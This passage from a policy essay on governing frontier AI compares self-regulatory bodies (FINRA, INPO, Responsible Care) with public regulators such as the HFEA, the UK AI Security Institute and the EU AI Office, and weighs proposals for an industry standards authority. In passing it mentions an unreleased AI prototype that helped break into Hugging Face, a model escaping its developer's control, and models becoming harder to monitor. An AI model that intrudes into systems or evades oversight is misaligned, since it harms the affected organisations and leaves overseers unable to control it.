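Governments can face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies, with no higher government to impose a penalty. They are then in the position of the strangers on the beach. Their situation also meets Collins's condition, because no existing body can bind them all. A thesis on climate change, *Individuals, society and the world*, defends a collective duty to create a global institution, based on shared responsibility for harm and shared self-interest. Both grounds could apply to AI. A government that can't safely slow down alone would still have a duty to propose talks, answer other governments' proposals and help build ways to check that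 governments keep an agreement.

By default, governments are responsible for building institutions to govern AI within their borders, even when they neglect to do so. Internationally, each government has only a duty to help form a body that could act, and nobody can enforce that duty.

### What developers owe in the meantime

A company can meet many of its obligations by obeying the law if the state does its job. If the state fails, obeying the law may not be enough, because the law requires too little. That doesn't mean developers should govern in the state's place, since nobody elected them and they would be making rules about their own products. Mulgan's objection that it is unfair to expect firms to solve public problems also has some force.

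It is fair to expect developers to support rules that bind them, because they help create the problem and have knowledge that legislators need. A rule that also binds their rivals avoids most of the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. A company that takes this duty seriously would back particular bills with real penalties, publish what its lobbyists ask for, and give legislators unfavourable evidence as well as favourable. Merely saying that AI needs regulation would commit it to nothing. It could reasonably oppose a bad bill if it proposed an alternative that would restrain the company at least as much.

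Companies may also support rules that mainly hurt their competitors. Outsiders can easily suspect this, as Aidan Gomez did when he accused the largest labs of forming a cartel. One way to test a company's sincerity is to ask whether it would want the same rule if it were in fifth place instead of first. Legislators should still make the final decision, because even a sincere company may confuse its own interests with everyone's.

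A company that spends heavily to defeat regulation also can't excuse itself by saying that the lack of regulation forced it to race. O'Neill's distinction is less useful for such a company, because it has helped decide what the state will demand of it.

Building an institution takes time, and Kahn argued that people may also have a duty of restraint while they wait. In one of her examples, three chemicals are harmless separately but produce a deadly gas if they mix in a lake. Twenty people release the first chemical, 30 the second and 40 the third, and any amount of all three is enough to kill six people.

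The philosopher Derek Parfit's principle, as Kahn applies it, would require only the 20 to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. She prefers an approach based on Julia Nefsky's work, under which all 90 must stop as long as the outcome is still uncertain and stopping could help prevent the deaths. This is more demanding, but it is fairer and can still work if some people disobey.

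The difference can be large. Suppose each person who ought to stop has an independent 99% chance of doing so. If only the 20 ought to stop, the chance that all of them do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If all 90 ought to stop, the deaths are prevented as long as everyone in at least one of the three groups does. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − 0.99²⁰)(1 − 0.99³⁰)(1 − 0.99⁴⁰) ≈ 98%

Building a dangerous AI model also requires several things, including chips, data centres and a developer to train it. If the effort to prevent one relies only on the leading developers holding back, a single developer that refuses may be enough to spoil it. Chipmakers and cloud providers can offer some protection in that case by refusing to supply the reckless developer, as far as competition law allows.

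On Nefsky's approach, the reason for restraint disappears if the harm is certain to happen anyway. A developer might claim the harm is certain because someone else will build the same model. That claim is more plausible for one of 90 people at a lake than for one of a handful of companies whose decisions the others watch closely. Even if the company were right, it would still have to help build the institution, because its argument for carrying on is that nobody can make the others stop.

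## Self-regulation under a public supervisor

Governments have the legal power to govern AI, while companies have most of the expertise and money. A supervised self-regulator is meant to combine these strengths. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes it as a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. Such bodies regulate American stockbrokers, futures traders, electricity companies and racehorse owners.

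| | Trade association | Supervised self-regulator | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The members | The industry's body, with the agency's approval | The government |
| Whether a company can stay out | Yes | Not if it wants to do business | No, because the law applies to everyone |
| Who pays | The members | The industry, through compulsory fees | Taxpayers, or companies through fees set by law |
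| Who hears appeals | The association, if anyone | The agency, then the courts | Usually the courts |

The Frontier Model Forum is much closer to a trade association. When Thomas first wrote about it in April, every major American developer except xAI belonged, but it had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without these features.

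### Chemicals

Responsible Care, which American chemical companies began after the Bhopal disaster, had many rules but almost no means of enforcing them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's industrial chemicals, required them all to take part. But members reported on their own progress, and in the early years the association neither published each company's results nor required outside inspections. It could expel a company that ignored the rules, but apparently never did in the 1990s.

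Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 plants owned by roughly 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because a big refinery usually releases more than a small paint factory even if its managers are more careful, they compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. They then checked whether members improved faster than non-members on this measure.

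Members improved more slowly than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. The whole industry cut its releases during these years, so a member could point to real progress that the programme probably hadn't caused. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because careless companies can join for the reputation and leave the hard work to others.

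Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later confirmed the disappointing result for pollution, but a separate study of theirs found that the programme sharply reduced accidents at members' plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Shared advice may be enough when companies already want the result, but not when they would rather avoid the cost. An AI body without penalties might therefore help companies protect their model weights from theft but struggle to get them to delay a profitable release.

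### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry.

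INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its staff, along with engineers on loan from other companies, watch people work and read records. INPO then grades the plant, and in the years Rees studied, it showed the grades to the chief executives at an annual meeting. There, the head of a badly run company had to face peers whose businesses his mistakes could ruin. The companies' jointly owned insurer also required them to belong to INPO, and later charged less for plants with better grades.

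Peer pressure didn't always work on its own. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. While the plant was shut, INPO pressed the owner to change its management, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. This improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and operators gained experience. Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

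INPO has always had the backing of a powerful agency, the NRC, which has its own inspectors at every plant and the power to close any of them. Thomas calls INPO an unsupervised self-regulator, which is right only in the formal sense that the NRC doesn't approve INPO's standards.

Unlike AI companies, most nuclear companies in INPO's early years sold electricity in their own region without competitors, so they lost nothing by teaching another company to run a safer plant. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, which encourages frank inspections but doesn't show the public which plants deserve trust. An AI body that worked the same way might make models safer without producing the public trust Mulgan wanted.

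### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has legal powers that the chemical and nuclear bodies never had. To adopt a major new rule, FINRA proposes a text, the public comments on it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to approve the rule, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

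FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent ban. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. According to Thomas, FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

Even so, FINRA has a mixed record. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor ran, hardly ever quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which the dealers earned, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. FINRA and its predecessor also failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, although the SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings.

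The journalist Kahn (2026) collected more recent complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of putting the firms that fund it ahead of the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" but applied it to none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers thought at least 13 qualified.

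### What makes self-regulation work

Together the three histories suggest these conditions:

1. Every company whose failure could do serious harm has to belong, and leaving must cost it something it needs. Nuclear companies needed insurance and brokers need permission to trade.
2. The body has to inspect companies instead of relying on what they report.
3. Failing an inspection has to cost a company more than fixing the fault.
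4. A public agency has to be able and willing to act if the body doesn't.
5. Some of the people in charge have to be independent of the members.

INPO did well even though industry executives ran it, so independent directors may matter less when companies fear each other's accidents. Brokers had less reason to object to the pricing practices behind the Nasdaq scandal, because customers paid for them.

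An agency can be useful even if it rarely acts. In a speech quoted in a Cato Institute article, William O. Douglas, who led the SEC in the late 1930s, said the government would keep a loaded "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Suppose strict private rules would cost an industry $40 million a year and keep the government out, while government rules would cost it $100 million a year. If the industry does nothing, the government imposes its rules with probability p, for an expected cost of $100 million × p. Writing strict rules saves the industry money only if p is above 0.4. Companies therefore have less reason to regulate themselves well when the government looks unlikely to act.

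### How the AI proposal developed

In his April article, Thomas proposed that Congress create a supervising agency that would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulator. Every frontier developer would have to join. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological danger, for example, its developer would have to run more safety tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped those tests, the forum could fine it and suspend the model. In June, Google published a plan with the same basic structure.

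The idea became much better known on 14 July, when Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took it up in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary.

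Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Musk both called his proposal thoughtful. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) showed that the leaders of the main companies didn't agree on a single approach. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day, while Altman favoured an international forum.

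Kahn reported that Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. That change can take decades. FINRA's predecessor began in 1939, but Congress didn't generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983. American power companies had voluntary reliability standards for decades, and Congress made them compulsory only after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

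Hassabis's timing was good because developers were unhappy with the government's improvised restrictions on their models. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. According to the story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies that wanted consistent treatment.

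The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator. If one phone call from a company can help stop a supervisor from being created, the industry has little reason to fear government enforcement.

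### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The most detailed retelling is 李's Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It attributes the stalled White House draft to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. This reverses the order that worked for nuclear power, where the companies already faced a regulator when they founded INPO.

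The authority's reported functions include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for incident reports, certifying auditors and clarifying how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. Those functions meet few of the conditions above:

| Condition | What the reported plan offers |
|---|---|
| Companies can't easily stay out | No legal duty to join. Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be in the first round of assessments |
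| The body inspects for itself | It would support outside testers, but the working group hasn't decided whether it should also test models |
| Failure is expensive | No enforcement powers announced |
| A public agency stands behind it | None. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but wouldn't supervise the authority |
| Some leaders are independent | Possible leaders include former officials such as Condoleezza Rice, and possible science advisers include METR's Beth Barnes, but it is unclear who could dismiss them |

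Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based the plan on FINRA. As reported, the plan looks more like Responsible Care, because it has standards but no known way to punish a member that ignores them.

The authority could still do useful work, though none of it would slow a developer determined to rush. It could set a common format for incident reports and create a single certificate that determines who may carry out the White House accord's audits. It could also make vague promises precise, so that outsiders could check them more easily.

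Without a law behind it, the authority is also exposed to competition law. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For stronger protection, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards, once CAISI has approved them.

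The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026. 李 reported that an anonymous person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new body without solving the problem.

### Who supervises and who sits on the board

The Treasury's plan names the SEC as supervisor. The SEC has by far the most experience overseeing self-regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, which already tests models, and separate CAISI from the standards institute that houses it.

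CAISI has the technical staff but not much stability. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for independence, and wants only the board to be able to remove its members. But if the supervisor follows the president's wishes, the board may have no backing when a powerful company defies it.

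FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so if the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win. Hassabis would put leading computer scientists on the AI board. Thomas prefers people who are good at oversight and politics, closer to activist investors than to eminent professors.

In April Thomas proposed giving each member company a seat, but by July he wanted the companies to elect a smaller number of representatives, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. New independent governors would need majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry governors. He hopes the industry will respect people chosen this way. But the rule would also let companies block candidates they expect to be strict, which seems a large concession to make for respect.

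Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that the board's mix of members can protect independence by itself. Public members' own interests may change over the years, and the board's priorities may change with them. The article recommends seats for allied governments and public interest groups, since people in Tokyo or London have little reason to trust a purely American industry body.

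It also raises a security problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues would publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most sensitive details about a model's abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these rules in place before the first secret finding, because the government might otherwise classify more and more of the findings.

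### Who pays

Expert testing is expensive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 300 of them would cost $300 million, far more than Congress usually pays for civil servants of this kind. He would raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise the $300 million. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate, so companies couldn't cut off the body's funding after a decision they disliked.

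Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards that define a safe model. Public interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one while keeping up the other. This proposal deals well with conflicts of interest, but Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source of neutral money. Bak-Coleman's research on evaluators' donors suggests that money unconnected to AI companies may be hard to find in this field.

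Their advice on testing is more modest than Hassabis's. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of declaring a particular model safe, because nobody yet knows how to measure frontier risks reliably. Such a certificate gives less assurance, but a single test result can become misleading as soon as the developer updates the model.

### Who must join, and what happens to open models

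Hassabis would let the body choose the benchmarks that determine which developers count as frontier, which would give its members some influence over who else has to join. Thomas would have the supervisor decide instead. He would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and later replace it with a test of what models can do. The threshold is easy to check but could miss important developers, because a company with a more efficient training method can build a strong model with fewer operations.

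He would also cover models that companies use only internally. Hassabis tied his 30-day review to release, so it would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download the weights and run a copy. Their developers may also be abroad and have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would put the duty on American companies that offer such a model to others. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company could deploy only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened their safeguards.

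This would probably work for a bank or a hospital, and Thomas argues that businesses account for most use of foreign models and much of the risk. But it would do little to stop someone who downloads a model at home to plan an attack. Thomas acknowledges that no scheme can fully solve this, and thinks the lasting answer is for countries to test their own companies' models and recognise each other's approvals. Meanwhile, Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

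Foreign companies would have to follow the American body's rules without a vote on them. Thomas considers this normal, since foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write. That reply is reasonable for companies, but it will hardly satisfy the governments that Nguyen and colleagues want to include.

### Objections to industry funding and membership

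Companies that pay their own regulator may expect gentle treatment. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. Those companies could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. AI developers that had to belong to a single body couldn't switch, so compulsory fees remove one of the worst pressures on the regulator. Its staff may still hope for a job at a member company, though, and a body with perhaps a dozen members may still get too close to those companies.

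Steele (2026) draws a stronger lesson from finance in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us*, arguing that self-regulators can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight. His argument is compatible with a supervised body if the supervisor has its own inspectors and uses its powers, but it is a serious objection to the Standards Authority as reported.

Competitors worry that the leading companies will write rules that keep others out. Cohere's Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and wrote, "The dispute is over who writes them", The Straits Times reported. Thomas replies that computing for frontier models already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs make little difference.

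His reply is convincing for the biggest developers but not for companies close behind them. A $50 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $5 billion model but 25% to the cost of a $200 million one. Hassabis would exempt anything below the frontier, which protects most startups, but a cheap model that performs very well would still face the full cost. Charging companies in proportion to their spending on computing, as Thomas proposes, would share out the body's own budget more fairly but wouldn't reduce the cost of running the tests.

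### Whether the American constitution allows it

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, considers FINRA itself unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, bases this view on the Appointments Clause, which requires people who exercise real executive power to be appointed through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without any such appointment, and Morgan sees no reason why an AI version would be different.

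Courts have limited what FINRA can do alone, but they have not abolished it. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so Morgan's argument could still succeed elsewhere.

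The Examiner article, by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, proposes a division of labour that would reduce the legal risk. The private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, and a federal agency would approve binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. This would remove much of the power that Morgan objects to. It would also slow the body down when speed matters most, such as when a developer is about to release a dangerous model. Congress could set a deadline for the agency and keep the model on hold in the meantime.

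### Whether such bodies turn into government agencies

The Cato Institute predicts that an AI self-regulator would gradually become, effectively, part of the government. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges with wide freedom to govern themselves. After the exchanges fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's power over their rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Courts have since demanded more government review of serious penalties. Each step made the system more accountable but reduced the speed and flexibility that had justified private regulation.

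Cato would therefore split the work among several private bodies. One might work under the federal cybersecurity agency on hacking, and another under the health department on biological risks. CAISI would decide which models need testing and set a minimum standard. Evaluators could compete to develop better tests, but the government would decide whether to punish a company or block a model.

Specialist bodies would probably know their subjects better, but one AI model can help with hacking, biology and much else, so its developer might need approval from all of them. It is also unclear which existing agency would take responsibility for a model that escapes its developer's control, although Cato's article begins with that danger. Developers might also look for the most lenient competing evaluator, as bond issuers did. Cato recognises this risk and relies on the federal minimum standard to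 contain it.

Drift towards government control isn't necessarily a failure. The SEC gained powers partly because brokers and exchanges had not policed themselves well, and someone who shares Mulgan's view might see that as the system correcting itself. INPO has stayed private for more than 40 years, perhaps because it leaves fines and plant closures to the NRC. Hoefer would give any compulsory AI self-regulator a five-year limit, after which it would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel. Congress would then decide openly how much power the body should have. But a divided Congress might fail to vote, and the rules would lapse even if they were working.

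## Public commissions, regulators and international bodies

If self-regulators tend to become part of the government, as Cato predicts, a legislature could create a public body from the start, but it would have to decide what kind. A commission of inquiry takes evidence and gives advice that nobody has to follow. A testing institute examines the technology and reports its findings, but can't stop anyone from using it. A regulator can stop companies from acting, because they need its permission or must obey its orders.

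Mulgan's proposed commission would have combined powers to investigate with some power to act. But in human fertilisation, his example of how to earn trust, an inquiry came first, followed by a voluntary scheme and then, years after the inquiry, a regulator.

### How Britain came to license embryo research

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Researchers could now study living human embryos, and no British law regulated that research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Her committee of 16 wrote in 1984 that people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", though its members disagreed about where to put them. Three wanted to ban embryo research altogether.

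The majority recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, just before the first trace of the spinal cord appears. The limit was easy to understand and check because it was a fixed number of days. It also restricted scientists very little, because nobody came close to keeping an embryo alive that long until 2016.

Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to outlaw it, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional college responded that year by setting up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and wrote guidelines but had no legal power. The authority wanted a law to replace it, and in 1989 it changed "Voluntary" in its name to "Interim". In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation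 and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened in August 1991, 13 years after Louise Brown's birth.

In the UK, it is a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The authority inspects clinics and can suspend or withdraw their licences. Doctors and embryo researchers can't chair it and must make up less than half of its other members. Clinics' fees pay for most of its work, so an industry can fund its regulator without controlling it.

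Parliament probably helped people trust the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) by openly deciding the main moral questions and leaving the authority to apply the answers. The HFEA probably also earned trust by publishing each clinic's results and consulting the public before new techniques arrive. It began consulting in 2012 on mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a second woman's egg to prevent inherited disease. Parliament approved the technique in 2015, and in 2025 doctors reported the first eight British babies born through it. Ministers planned to abolish the HFEA in 2010, but the government dropped the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation objected.

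But people may have accepted IVF mainly because it gave families children they badly wanted. Americans widely approve of it too, though the United States has no comparable national authority. The countries differ more over embryo research, which Congress has barred from federal funding since 1996. The British authority therefore seems to have mattered most for work that, like much of frontier AI research, offered the public a distant benefit but raised an immediate moral worry.

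### What carries over to AI

An inquiry before legislation, a lay majority and open votes on what to forbid would all suit AI. An AI regulator would also have fewer organisations to supervise than the HFEA, which licenses more than 100 clinics. Perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models.

But those companies operate worldwide. British inspectors can enter a fertility clinic in Britain. Some patients go abroad for treatment they can't get at home, but that takes effort and money, while a model trained in California can reach British users in seconds. A British regulator could stop a company from selling the model in Britain but would have no authority over how the company trained it.

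AI also changes much faster than embryo research. The 14-day limit lasted more than 30 years, whereas a limit on AI could be out of date within months. Nobody has found a threshold for AI that tracks danger closely and is as easy to check as a number of days.

The voluntary stage worked partly because scientists had just seen MPs vote to ban their research. They had strong reasons to show they could follow rules, and to want a law that would protect whatever research it allowed. American AI developers face a much weaker threat from Congress, so a voluntary body may not lead to a law in the same way.

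### What became of Mulgan's commission

In July 2018 Nesta said the government was implementing the commission Nesta had proposed, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre opened that November inside the government's digital department. It could study problems and advise ministers, who promised to respond publicly to its recommendations. But it had no power to make companies hand over information or change anything they did. The government had said it intended to give the centre a basis in law, but never did.

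The centre's 2020 review of bias in algorithms recommended that public bodies disclose how they use algorithms in important decisions, and the government published a standard format for these disclosures in 2021. This may have made the state more open about its own use of AI, but it put no obligation on the companies that build AI.

In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. It lowered nearly 40% of them, and ministers abandoned it after days of protest. The case showed the weakness of an advisory body, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no authority to inspect the algorithm before it was used. The centre's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired the exam regulator, so an inspection by the centre would have raised doubts about independence.

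The government closed the centre's advisory board in September 2023. In February 2024 it renamed the centre, by then a team in the science department, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Ministers could do this without asking Parliament because no law protected the centre, whereas they would have needed Parliament's approval to abolish the HFEA.

Mulgan suspected that too many British institutions began as a way "to give the appearance of action". He also described an "iron law of incumbent scepticism", by which leaders of existing institutions doubt the need for new ones, sometimes rightly. The centre's history is evidence that advice alone isn't enough, but it is weak evidence of whether Mulgan's own proposal would have worked, because he had asked for formal powers.

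### What the AI Security Institute can do

The British government created a £100 million AI taskforce in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish research and free testing software.

Britain's AI Safety Institute depends on companies for access to their models, because it was set up without power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had yet to let the institute test a model before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Cooperation had improved, but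 each company still decided what to share and when.

Voluntary access has some advantages. Companies may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them, and the institute could start work without waiting for a law. It has also built the expertise that a future British regulator would need. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

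### The powers governments have now

The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on the most advanced ones. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. California and New York have passed narrower laws.

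| Part of clout | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that agree to take part | Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU | Large frontier developers |
| Access to information | Whatever a developer agrees to show | Can demand documents and access to models | Published safety policies and compulsory incident reports |
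| Power to set rules | None | Enforces duties in the Act, with a code of practice for the details | Companies write their own policies |
| Power to punish | None | Large fines and removal from the market | Fines of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Staying power | A developer can stop cooperating | A developer must give up its European customers to leave | A developer can't easily give up either state, but Congress could override the laws |

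The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing force:

1. It can require a company to hand over documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a serious risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* says this can include access to source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the work.
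3. It can require the company to fix the problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the measures can go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

The Commission can also accept a company's promise to reduce a serious risk and make that promise legally binding. Anthropic was able to rewrite its own safety guarantee in February 2026, but dropping a promise that the Commission had made binding would have broken the law.

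The highest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn it €50 million, and it expects the full fine, the fine deters it once the chance of getting caught exceeds 1 in 12. In California, a single $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a $50 million gain even if the company were certain to be caught, so the rest of the deterrence there has to come from publicity and fines for repeated violations.

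### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office started quickly but with a small staff. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

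These are all uses of the mildest power. In November three campaign groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The European Commission's record on social media suggests that enforcing AI rules may take a while. Its rules for large platforms took effect in August 2023 and it opened a case against X within months, but it didn't issue its first fine under those rules, €120 million against X, until December 2025. Platforms change fairly slowly, but an AI developer might release several new models during an investigation of that length.

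The EU also heard about the Hugging Face breach late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This may help the Office learn what companies would rather not disclose. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful that it can do much about an unreleased model in an American laboratory.

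Companies also keep some freedom over how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused and can expect more questions than the signatories. This seems a sensible way to use voluntary commitments, because a company that refuses one still has the same legal duties.

### American states and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety policy and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates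 a state office to oversee developers.

These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, since a company that breaks its own published policy can face a fine. But because the company writes the policy, it has a reason to promise little. Neither law requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

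Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
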